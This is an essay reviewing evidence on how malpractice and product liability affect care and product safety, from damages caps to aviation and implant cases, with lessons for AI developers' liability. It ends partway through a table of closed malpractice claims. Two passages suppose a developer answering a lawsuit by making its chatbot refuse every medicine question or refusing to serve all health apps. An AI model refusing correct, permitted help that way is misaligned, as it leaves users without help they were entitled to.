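American medicine is a good place to test the economic theory of liability because states have changed their rules on malpractice (negligence by a doctor or hospital) many times since the 1970s, and hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to patients. If having to pay damages for harm keeps doctors careful, care should get worse where a state reduces those damages. Most studies found no detectable decline. But care seems to have improved a good deal where it had been poor and a state raised the legal standard of care.

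### Comparing states before and after a reform

Researchers have mostly studied caps on noneconomic damages, the money a patient receives for pain and suffering. A patient injured in a botched operation can still recover her medical bills and lost wages in full, but for decades California allowed her no more than $250,000 for the pain. Noneconomic damages make up over half of the typical malpractice award, so a cap can substantially reduce what defendants pay for causing harm.

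Suppose complications fall from 16 to 15 per 100 births after a state adopts a cap. That looks like good news, but over the same years they fell from 16 to 14 in states that kept their old rules. The state with the cap ended up one complication per 100 births worse than expected. Economists call this comparison "difference-in-differences" and usually estimate it with an equation like this one:

Q = state effect + year effect + β × CAP + controls + error

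Q is the complication rate in a given state and year, and CAP is 1 if the state has a cap that year and 0 if it doesn't. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as an older population. The year effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as a new drug. β is the effect of the cap, which is 1 in this example.

The method works only if outcomes in the states would have followed parallel trends without the reform. If a state adopts a cap in the same year that it cuts hospital budgets, the estimated effect of the cap will include the effect of the budget cuts. Researchers can partly check the assumption by looking at whether the states' trends were already diverging before the law changed.

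When states adopt caps in different years, the estimates partly compare late adopters with early ones, which can also bias the results if the effects of a cap build up slowly. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, review more than 100 findings and note that few of the studies correct for this bias, which econometricians have only recently understood. Even an unbiased comparison would show only what happens when doctors face somewhat less liability, because patients can still sue in states with caps.

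A cap on damages helps doctors mainly by making lawsuits less worthwhile for patients and their lawyers, rather than by saving doctors money. Most doctors have insurance, and claims seldom exceed it. Currie and MacLeod (2006) explain in *First Do No Harm?* that insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a careless obstetrician pays about as much as a careful one nearby. Claims are settled six years after the injury, on average. Doctors still hate being sued, because it is stressful and takes up their time, and because any payment is recorded in a federal database that hospitals can search.

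Caps seem to lower malpractice risk. Among the better-designed studies of caps and of malpractice reform in general, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of lower risk, three null results and no increases. It is less clear whether doctors notice. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, a 2020 editorial in the medical journal JAMA, says doctors tend to understand the law poorly and don't respond to actual differences in their exposure to it.

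### What 37 studies found

For *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues looked for every American study since 1990 that compared the quality of care under higher and lower liability risk, and found 37. Some studies measured risk by state reforms such as caps on damages, and others by insurance premiums or by the number or size of payments to patients.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability improved care | At least some evidence |
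| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Several studies appear in more than one row. The last column makes the case for liability look stronger than it is, because many of those studies ran a lot of statistical models and found an effect in only a few. Sloan and colleagues, who studied births in 1995, found the expected effect in two of 23 models. Dhankhar and Khan ran 56 models in 2009. More liability was associated with better outcomes in two and worse outcomes in one. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 56.

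A few studies found larger effects. Lakdawalla and Seabury estimated that when malpractice awards per resident doubled, a county's death rate from all causes fell by 2%. Mello and colleagues call this surprisingly large, since medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths. A study of heart attack patients linked one extra paid claim per 100,000 people to a 13% lower risk of dying in hospital, but found no link with the size of the payments. Carlson and colleagues found that emergency doctors rose by about 6.5 percentile ranks in patient satisfaction (plausible range 0.7 to 12.4) after someone filed a claim against them.

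Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. They limit this conclusion to hospitals, because few researchers have studied care elsewhere.

Some of the null results are weak evidence. Bad care leads to claims, so a study that relates the number of claims to injuries can miss real deterrence. Most studies measured liability for a whole state or county, and none measured how much risk individual doctors thought they faced. According to the JAMA editorial, lumping subtle reforms together with premiums and claims may also have biased the findings toward no effect. But if liability had a large effect on hospital care, at least some of these many different comparisons would probably have found it.

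Mello and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect might be small. Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim, and many claims have little merit, so doctors don't treat claims as reliable information about their work. Insurance shields them from the cost of claims. Some mistakes are momentary lapses that no threat would prevent. Doctors also complain that they don't know what the law requires in a given situation.

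### "Pressure to do what?"

Frakes, who also worked on the review, had earlier examined that last problem with the physician and economist Anupam Jena in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2014). They complain that researchers had talked about liability "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" In malpractice cases, courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do, so the law enforces a standard that the profession sets for itself.

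In their model, a doctor deciding whether to take a precaution underestimates how much it helps. Suppose a diabetes check costs her $100 in time and trouble. It is worth $150 to a certain kind of patient, but she and her colleagues believe it is worth only $80, so none of them offers it. If such a patient comes to harm, he can't win a malpractice suit, because she did what doctors customarily do. Doubling or halving the damages therefore doesn't change whether she offers the check. Damages influence her only when she isn't sure what a court will regard as customary and does a little extra to be safe.

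Now suppose the law requires the check. Offering it still seems to her like a net loss of $20, but if she doesn't, she owes the patient the $150 benefit he missed. So she will offer it, and she would do so even if a cap halved the damages to $75.

To test this, Frakes and Jena used a national sample of hospital records from 1979 to 2005. They measured deaths among patients with conditions that always require hospital care, such as heart attacks and strokes, and hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented, such as those for uncontrolled diabetes. They also counted injuries to mothers and preventable complications during childbirth, and used patients' own reports to measure cancer screening from 1987 to 2008.

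Damages caps made almost no difference to care. After a state adopted one, the death rate rose by an estimated 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.2% to a rise of 6.6%. The other hospital measures and cancer screening barely changed. About 8% of the patients in the death-rate sample died, so a rise of 6.6% would mean roughly five more deaths per 1,000 patients. The simplest version of the analysis can't rule out a rise that large, which would matter a great deal. With controls for other reforms and for each state's trend, the top of the interval falls to 2.2%, or fewer than two extra deaths per 1,000.

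Frakes and Jena then studied a reform that changed the legal standard. Under the "locality rule", courts compared a doctor with others in the same area. Between 1980 and 1999, thirteen states and the District of Columbia replaced this rule with a national standard. The legal standard therefore rose where local care had been worse than the national average, and arguably fell where it had been better.

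In the table, every outcome is something bad, so a minus sign means that care improved.

| Outcome | After a damages cap | After a higher standard | Same, with controls and state trends | After a lower standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in hospital | +0.8% | −7.6% | −9.0% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | +0.3% | −47.4% | −22.3% | −1.4% |
| Injuries to mothers | −2.2% | −12.6% | −28.6% | −4.3% |
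| Preventable birth complications | −1.2% | −40.3% | −42.0% | +11% |

Medical care improved on every measure where the law began to require a higher standard, and these improvements were much larger than the changes after any cap on damages. Care didn't clearly get worse where the law lowered the standard. The 11% rise in birth complications may be an exception. Deaths also rose, but mostly before the law changed.

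This lopsided pattern indicates that fear of lawsuits was not the only reason doctors improved, since some of them would then have slackened when the standard fell. Frakes and Jena suggest that the new standard may have worked partly because doctors learned from it what good care was, and a doctor who has learned a better practice has little reason to give it up. This is the strongest evidence in malpractice research that the content of a legal standard matters more than how much liability costs.

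This result still deserves some caution. States that start with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, because part of the bad start was bad luck. Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were already catching up before the reform, which partly addresses this concern. But the 14 jurisdictions split into two groups, so each estimate depends on only a few places. It's also hard to believe that a new legal test nearly halved avoidable hospital stays, and the estimate falls by about half when controls are added. In the version published in 2016, Frakes and Jena say only that quality "may improve" when the legal standard is higher.

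The new standard required doctors to keep up with doctors elsewhere. It didn't list any treatments, but they could find out what those doctors did. A standard can therefore be vague and still useful if it refers to something people can look up, such as common practice or written rules. Ramakrishnan's proposal to penalize AI developers for lacking a precaution that a comparable company already uses would work similarly. It would do the most to improve companies that lag behind, but it wouldn't push any company to adopt a precaution that none uses yet. Ordinary negligence law defers less to custom than malpractice law does, so courts could demand more of AI developers than the industry's usual practice. If they don't, higher damages will give the industry as a whole little reason to improve on that practice.

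### Studies in which caps made care worse

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached a different conclusion about caps after studying Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted them between 2003 and 2005. They found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose afterwards. *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015), a review of an early draft by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, puts the increase at 10% to 15% compared with 26 states that had no caps in those years. Deaths didn't rise noticeably. Zabinski and Black thought hospitals and doctors were making more mistakes, but mostly not fatal ones.

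Zabinski and Black measured safety with indicators that a federal health agency designed to find likely medical errors, such as accidental cuts during surgery, from hospital billing records. These indicators miss many injuries. Mello and colleagues, who reviewed a 2018 version, call the study an outlier but found no obvious weakness in it beyond its narrow focus on caps on damages. Outside obstetrics, 62 of the study's 93 models of nonfatal injuries showed more harm after a cap, far more than chance would produce. But only five states changed their laws, so something else that happened in those states could be responsible, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge.

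Currie and MacLeod studied a 10% sample of American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their liability laws. Caps on noneconomic damages raised preventable complications by 6% and cesarean sections by about 5%. The caps had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, which suggests that doctors had changed their behavior. Newborns' scores on the Apgar test, a quick check of their condition at birth, stayed the same.

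The timing supports this reading. Currie and MacLeod found that doctors changed their behavior before caps ended but not before they began. A new cap usually doesn't apply to earlier injuries, so doctors have no reason to change their behavior before it takes effect. But when a court strikes down a cap, patients with cases already under way can also claim the larger damages, so doctors who expect the ruling have a reason to be careful in advance.

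Many states also reformed joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect all of her damages from any one of the defendants, even one that bears little of the blame. If a doctor was 80% at fault and the hospital 20%, the patient could make the hospital pay everything. The reforms let a patient collect the full amount only from a defendant that bore at least half the blame. The same study found that preventable complications fell by 13% and cesareans by 7% after the reforms.

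Currie and MacLeod think care improved because the reform tied each defendant's liability more closely to its own mistakes. This could happen even though the reform didn't raise the total price of harm. Later research on childbirth mostly supports the finding that care improved. Across all the studies of this reform, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better obstetric outcomes, three null results and no findings of worse outcomes.

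In the warfarin case, a court might have to divide the blame between the model's developer and the company behind the health app. In Tsoy's model, the division makes no difference to safety, because the two companies can bargain over who does the safety work. Doctors and hospitals could in principle bargain too, but the division seems to have mattered for them anyway. If the same is true of AI, a court that works out which company caused the failure could improve safety more than one that simply awards more money.

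### Why the studies disagree

Researchers reached different findings partly because they measured different outcomes. Many counted deaths, which depend on much besides the doctor's care. If weaker liability mainly causes more tears in childbirth or accidental cuts in surgery, death rates will hardly change.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Frakes and Jena also looked at injuries to mothers and found no effect. But they mostly studied other caps. Most of the caps in their data date from the 1980s, and their hospital records end in 2005, when the newest of the five caps that Zabinski and Black examined had barely taken effect. According to Engstrom, Zabinski and Black found that care declined gradually, so a study that ends soon after a cap begins could easily miss the change.

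Frakes and Jena object that Currie and MacLeod's estimates for the 1990s rely on a small number of places, because few states changed their caps in those years. Results also depend on how researchers treat reforms that states passed together. In Currie and MacLeod's data, about 60% of births under a cap were in states that had also reformed joint and several liability. The two reforms seem to have opposite effects, so a study that combines them may find no effect from either. But their effects are hard to separate when states often pass both together, and Currie and MacLeod concede that this could have distorted their own estimates.

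The results are also closer than they look. The 6% rise in preventable complications that Currie and MacLeod found is within Frakes and Jena's confidence interval, which runs up to 6.9% in the simplest version of their analysis. Zabinski and Black found 7% more injuries in one type of birth, and Frakes and Jena's estimates with full controls do not rule out a 15% rise in injuries to mothers. All three studies are consistent with caps causing a modest increase in nonfatal injuries, but also with a smaller effect, or none, in most states.

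In the newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, conclude that caps generally haven't harmed patients. They include studies published up to 2025, but few of these measure injuries directly. They acknowledge that a null result may mean only that a study was too imprecise to detect an effect. The evidence against a large general effect of caps on deaths is much stronger than the evidence against a small effect on injuries.

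### When patients can't sue at all

If weaker liability doesn't make care much worse, perhaps some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits never helped patients. Researchers call this defensive medicine. It can mean doing too much, such as ordering a scan the patient doesn't need, or too little, such as turning away a risky patient who would have benefited from surgery. To show that a treatment is defensive, a researcher has to show both that doctors change it when liability changes and that patients are no better off for it.

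The American military provides an unusually good test of how liability affects care. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but family members treated there can. Both groups can sue over care at civilian hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied what happened when hospitals on military bases closed and more patients went to civilian ones. Soldiers who switched gained the right to sue. Their family members already had that right, so the change in family members' care shows the effect of switching hospitals alone. Subtracting that change from the change in soldiers' care gives the effect of liability.

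A study found "suggestive evidence" that hospitals spent 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to them. Immunity from suits is a harder test than any damages cap because it removes the threat of a suit completely. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, the researchers say that much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests. They also say that 5% is too small for fear of lawsuits to explain much of America's medical spending. Some of the extra tests may still have helped patients, even though the study found no measurable harm to those who received less care.

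Research on caps is less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio report a 2022 study by Panthöfer in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after a cap, with no change in hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics can prevent, so the extra prescriptions appear to have been wasteful. But Ellenbogen and colleagues recently found that caps adopted in North Carolina and Tennessee in 2011 had no effect on testing, and another study found that caps increased spending on scans among Medicare patients. *Defensive healthcare practice* (2024), a systematic review of qualitative research, suggests that caps alone may do little if medical culture and regulation still encourage defensive habits.

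In a 2020 study of military births, which Courtemanche and Garuccio summarize, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed more cesareans when they couldn't be sued. Many people would expect the opposite, because they blame lawsuits for America's high rate of cesareans, on the theory that a doctor who operates can't be accused of having waited too long. The health of mothers and babies didn't measurably change.

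Currie and MacLeod had already offered an explanation. A cesarean is often quicker than a long labor, and American doctors have typically earned about twice as much for one, so convenience and money favor operating in a borderline case. But surgery can injure the mother or the baby, and the fear of a lawsuit may deter the doctor. Military doctors draw salaries, so time is a likelier motive for them than fees. Other research on cesareans is divided. Five of the better-designed studies of caps found no effect, at least for a main group of patients. Cano-Urbina and Montanera, however, reported in 2023 that caps reduced cesareans among women who had received timely prenatal care and increased them among women who had received it late or not at all.

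Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage some other kinds of surgery too. In *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?*, Chen, Floyd and colleagues (2022) studied older patients with broken shoulders. Additional surgery was associated with more successful treatment, but also more deaths, in states with lower liability than in states with higher liability. They suggest that surgeons who worry less about being sued may operate on riskier patients. The study compared states rather than outcomes before and after a legal change, so the results may reflect other differences between the states. But it illustrates why counting treatments can't show whether liability makes doctors safer. A surgeon who turns down a frail patient avoids a possible surgical death and lawsuit, but the patient may lose the use of an arm. An AI developer could respond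 similarly to the warfarin suit by making its chatbot refuse every question about medicines, including those it would have answered correctly.

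## What happened to product safety when manufacturers' liability changed

The history of product liability may be a better guide to AI developers than malpractice, because AI developers are more like manufacturers than doctors. Doctors decide how careful to be with each patient, while a manufacturer settles much of a product's safety when it designs the product, and every unit it sells has the same strengths and faults. The history gives little reason to hope that higher liability costs will lead to better designs. When those costs jumped, several makers of small planes and suppliers of implant materials stopped selling. Makers of medical scanners did fix a specific danger, but they did so after a publicized accident, without any change in the liability rules.

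### Small aircraft

Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building small planes since around 1930, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying when American liability law became stricter. The economist Alexander Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the manufacturers then discovered that people could sue them over essentially any aircraft they had ever made.

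*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) puts the industry's cost of paying and fighting claims at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Sales of new planes fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988. Piper went bankrupt. In May 1986 Cessna suspended production of everything except its Citation jets and the Caravan, but people kept suing it over the small planes it no longer made. The manufacturers blamed liability for the collapse in sales. They had an interest in saying so, and the early 1980s also brought a deep recession, but a ninefold rise in liability costs must have hurt their business.

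This is an extreme case of lag. Suppose a Cessna engineer chose a fuel valve in 1955 and the company paid for a crash in 1985. By the next year Cessna had stopped making the plane, so the payment couldn't lead to a better version of it. The engineer couldn't have guessed in 1955 how courts would treat the valve 30 years later, so the payment couldn't have improved the original design either, though it could still drive the company out of business.

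Andrew Craig and Robert Martin, whose 1991 studies Polinsky and Shavell summarize, found no sign that the rising costs had made planes safer. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling since 1950, and it fell more slowly after strict liability arrived. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Martin had represented Beech as a lawyer, and an accident rate that has already fallen a long way tends to level off. With so few new planes being sold, even a much safer design would also have taken many years to affect the overall rate.

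The fall in sales may have caused accidents. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that the drop in new purchases aged the fleet and thereby raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. Under the act, owners and passengers generally can't sue a plane's manufacturer over an accident if the plane has fewer than 20 seats and is at least 18 years old. The law covered about two-thirds of the existing fleet immediately. A typical manufacturer had faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, and by 2001 it faced about 80. Cessna started making small planes again, and Piper reorganized and returned to the market in 1995.

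The Act also let economists study how customers respond when the law relieves a manufacturer of liability. Accident figures usually combine two effects, because the manufacturer may become less careful and its customers more careful. But a Cessna that turned 18 in 1994 had been built by 1976, so the Act could not change how carefully it was made. If such planes started having fewer accidents, their owners and pilots must have changed their behavior. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture.

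| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
| --- | --- |
| Planes over 18, before and after the Act | −11% |
| Planes that turned 18 after the Act, before and after their birthday | −12% |
| 19-year-old planes compared with 17-year-old planes | about −15%, not statistically significant |
| Planes over 18, before and after an imaginary law in 1987 | small increase, not statistically significant |

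About 7.4 planes in every 1,000 have an accident in a given year, so an 11% fall prevents slightly less than one accident per 1,000 planes a year. The first estimate ranges from 10% to 19%, depending on how the model treats aging. Tabarrok gives 13.6% in Marginal Revolution for the version of the study published in 2012. The imaginary law is a check on the method, because if planes became safer at 18 years old for some other reason, the 1987 test should have detected that too.

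Owners retired some of their older planes and flew about two-thirds fewer hours at night, when crashes are more often fatal. They had flown few hours at night to begin with, though, and the data on flying hours cover only two years after the Act.

Pilots' precautions were harder to measure, because investigators record them only after a crash, and careless pilots crash more. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that officials blamed on weather alone, assuming that these are as likely to happen to careful pilots as to careless ones. In these accidents, the share of recorded precautions that pilots had taken rose by about a tenth. The precautions included wearing seat belts, filing a flight plan and having the plane inspected.

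The number of lives saved is less certain. Helland and Tabarrok estimate about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. The estimate for deaths assumes that fatal accidents declined as much as others, but when Helland and Tabarrok divided accidents by severity, only minor ones had declined. In the 2012 version, major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure also declined. That fits the idea that pilots became more careful, but the results by severity clearly depend on the method.

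Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The right to sue Cessna had worked like insurance for pilots. Pilots' associations still lobbied hard for the Act, apparently because they cared more about keeping manufacturers in business than about being able to sue them.

The experiment deliberately held the design of the planes fixed, so it did not test whether liability makes manufacturers design better ones. It does show that holding a manufacturer liable can make other people less careful, at least when they are trained pilots with plenty of safety information. The woman in the warfarin example had no comparable way to check her chatbot's answer, so losing the right to sue would probably do much less to make her careful.

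### Suppliers that left the market for implants

Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Many of its implants failed, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had far more money. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt around this time, and patients sued the companies that had supplied its silicone.

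These suppliers sold the same materials to many industries and earned only a small part of their revenue from medical implants. They had usually sold to implant makers with a warning that the supplier wasn't responsible for testing the finished device. After the lawsuits, many decided the business wasn't worth the risk and stopped supplying implant makers.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. It excluded jaw and breast implants, whose makers had obvious reasons to cut back. Patenting of all other implants, including heart valves and artificial hips, fell by 36% relative to non-implant devices after 1990. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers withdrew.

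American companies' patenting fell significantly even compared with that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. If patients had just become afraid of implants, foreign companies should have cut back as much as American ones. The material suppliers, which had plenty of other customers, didn't noticeably reduce their own patenting of polymers.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery only as an illustration, because other things also changed in those years. They estimate that losing the devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, a figure that leaves out any injuries those devices would have caused.

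Because the study excludes jaw implants, it doesn't show whether anyone built a better one. The lawsuits gave makers of heart valves almost no useful information, since they concerned other devices. Suppliers learned that they might have to pay a great deal for harm caused by products they didn't control, made by small companies. They could do little to make jaw implants safer, but they could stop selling to the companies that made them.

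### Scanners that gave too much radiation

In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set its CT scanners incorrectly. News organizations widely covered this and other overdoses that came to light around the same time.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that after the scandal, patents on ways to control radiation, protect patients from it or detect malfunctions more than doubled relative to patents on other features of radiation scanners. The comparison may exaggerate the increase if companies moved engineers away from those other features, but the result held with control groups that the scandal was less likely to have affected. Companies also released more new scanning products, and the increase came from ones that emphasized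 radiation safety.

Manufacturers added alerts and notifications to CT scanners to help prevent overdoses, many of them under new standards set by the industry association. They also made a harder change, reviving a method of constructing images that the industry had long ago put aside. This method was slower and gave poorer pictures, but it allowed much lower doses than adjusting the existing method could.

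Companies whose scanners hadn't been involved made changes too, and new companies entered the market. Hospitals performed fewer high-radiation scans and became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. The hospital had made the mistake, but companies still improved the feature at fault, because a scanner that warns the operator about a dangerous setting can prevent such mistakes.

No liability rule changed in 2009. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to hospitals' interest in safer machines, but the study can't separate it from concern about patients or reputation. Patents measure attempts at improvement, not injuries prevented. But everyone in the industry learned what had gone wrong in enough detail to work on it, and customers were willing to pay for a solution, neither of which was true for the polymer suppliers.

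CT scanners are a major product for the companies that make them, whereas DuPont could give up implants without much loss. A company that depends on a market has a stronger reason to repair its product, so this difference may explain the two industries' responses as well as the difference between publicity and lawsuits does.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combines data on lawsuits and new products at leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, the defendant became less likely to introduce new products, and so did other companies selling the same category of device. Other categories weren't affected, and the companies didn't patent less. The response was therefore much narrower than the retreat from implants. But the drop in new products could mean that companies were fixing faults, or only that they were waiting for the litigation to end.

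### How much liability is too much

Across manufacturing as a whole, liability seems to encourage research up to a point. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low to moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were working on designs.

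This pattern would reconcile much of the evidence, because a moderate liability cost gives a company a reason to find a safer design, while an enormous one gives it a reason to leave the market. The small-plane makers and polymer suppliers would be examples of companies facing enormous costs. However, Viscusi and Moore compared different companies rather than following what happened after a change in the law. Companies that invent many new products may face higher liability costs because the products are new, which would produce a similar correlation at low to moderate costs. It is also impossible to tell from a research budget how much of the money went to safety.

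In 2017, Galasso and Luo reported that companies patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, which gives some support to the idea that liability can encourage innovation. They think doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

In a 2007 study of tort reform and accidental deaths, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that product liability increases accidental deaths by making safety-enhancing goods and services more expensive, so that people use fewer of them, according to Polinsky and Shavell's summary. Nelson and Drews similarly blame liability for keeping old planes in service. The mechanism is plausible, but Rubin and Shepherd looked at accidents of all kinds, most of which don't involve a defective product. Other differences between states could also explain their result, as with damages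 caps in medicine.

### Whether markets and regulators are enough

In 2010 Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, questioned whether society needs product liability at all for widely sold products. They argued that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already bring about. They didn't assume that juries are biased or that damages are too high.

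Customers can react strongly to reports that a product is dangerous. Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons, and the share recovered to 24%. Audi's American sales fell 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Regulators also watch widely used products more closely. Polinsky and Shavell concede that these pressures are weaker when an injury is rare, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to the product.

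They support the argument with studies of three products, including small planes and cars. For cars, John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. He thought reputation and regulation would eventually have produced the improvements in all five cases without liability, but that liability had sometimes brought them about sooner.

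The third is the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose about twentyfold and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these doubtful benefits against the cost of running the system, which is roughly a dollar in legal and administrative expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

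In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that Polinsky and Shavell require much stronger evidence for liability than for its alternatives, treating a few falls in sales as evidence that markets work. But customers usually learn about a danger only after it has hurt people. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Customers can also react to the wrong cause. They punished Audi for a mechanical fault that may not have existed, and government researchers later blamed the drivers.

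Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that the three forces work together. Lawyers uncover a danger, reporters write about the lawsuit, and regulators read the reports. If lawmakers removed liability, the other two might weaken. Even if liability added nothing, they say, that wouldn't be a reason to abolish it rather than the regulation that duplicates it.

They think planes and vaccines are poor examples too. Pilots and passengers already want safe planes, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs because of how the human immune system works. Liability for harm that a company can't prevent works like a tax, as in Tsoy's model.

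Their strongest objection is that none of the studies covers manufacturers that customers couldn't sue at all. The studies cover only what happened when courts moved from negligence toward strict liability, or when lawsuits became more common. The aviation Act doesn't provide this evidence either, because it removed liability only for planes whose designs were already fixed.

Goldberg and Zipursky have the better argument about abolishing liability, because the evidence doesn't come close to showing that products would be as safe without it. Polinsky and Shavell are more persuasive about adding liability to a system that already has some, because researchers couldn't find that products became safer in several industries that faced much higher liability costs. A 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite in liability's favor suggests a possible reason. Executives in the study said that liability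 influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave them no clear direction.

### What carries over to AI

Lag does less damage when a developer runs its model on its own servers than it did in aviation. The developer can replace the model for every user in a day, while Cessna could only write to the owners of its old planes. If the new model has kept the fault, a lawsuit about last year's chatbot can still lead to a repair that protects everyone using the current one.

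Downloadable models are closer to old planes, because the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies already in use or make anyone switch. If courts held it liable for those copies indefinitely, it would eventually pay mostly for decisions it could no longer change. A cutoff like the one in the aviation Act might then make sense, especially for claims by companies that run the model and can test it themselves. It would make less sense for claims by those companies' patients or customers, who can't test it.

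The withdrawal of suppliers is probably the effect that applies most directly to AI. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw where harm is hard to predict and the smaller companies further down the supply chain would go bankrupt before paying for it, and they name AI and robotics as likely examples. A model developer that earns little from health apps could respond to the warfarin lawsuit by refusing to serve any of them, including those that handle drug interactions well. But unlike DuPont, it can often change the model to make the harm less likely, and it will have more reason to do so if health apps bring in a lot of money.

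Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability applies only partly to AI. Millions of people use the leading chatbots, and reporters readily write about their failures, so market pressure can be strong when a failure is dramatic and easy to trace. It will be weak when a chatbot reassures a man about a mole that is diagnosed as cancer two years later. It will be weaker still when the person harmed never used the system, such as the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who aren't its customers.

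A developer can add a warning about blood thinners almost immediately, much as the scanner makers added dose alerts. Training a model to keep track of everything a user has said about her health is more like the makers' other repair, changing how a scanner constructs its images. It could prevent many more injuries, but it takes longer and may make the product worse at something else.

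## What claim files and surveys show defendants learn from lawsuits

Researchers have read insurers' files and questioned the people who handle claims to find out what hospitals and manufacturers do with lawsuits, which comparisons of injury rates before and after a legal change can't show. Few injured patients sue, and many who do weren't harmed by a mistake, so claims give a defendant a distorted picture of the harm it causes. But each file is detailed. Anesthesiologists learned a good deal by pooling thousands of files, and most hospital risk managers say they learn from their own. Manufacturers seem to have learned much less, partly because their insurers dealt with the claims.

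### How well claims match mistakes

The Harvard Medical Practice Study is the best-known attempt to measure how many negligent injuries lead to a claim. Its researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984, then searched statewide data for claims by the same people. They judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, only eight of whom filed a claim. After the researchers weighted the sample to represent the whole state, the rate was about 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0% to 3.2%). That is close to the 2% assumed in the earlier example of a chatbot developer trying to count lawsuits.

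The patients in the sample filed 47 claims in all, so most claims came from people whom the reviewers didn't consider victims of negligence. Dividing the number of claims by the number of negligent injuries therefore overstates the share of victims who sued. Across the state there were about 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, which would put that share at about one in eight. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, argue that malpractice law puts too little financial pressure on hospitals and doctors mainly because claims are rare.

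In 2006, the health researcher David Studdert and his colleagues examined accuracy by having doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. A claim is closed once the patient drops it, the two sides settle or a court decides. The table covers 1,441 of the reviewed claims.

| What the reviewers found | Claims | Patient received money | Patient received nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An injury caused by an error | 889 | 653 (73%) | 236 (27%) |
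| An injury but no error | 515 | 145 (28%) | 370 (72%) |
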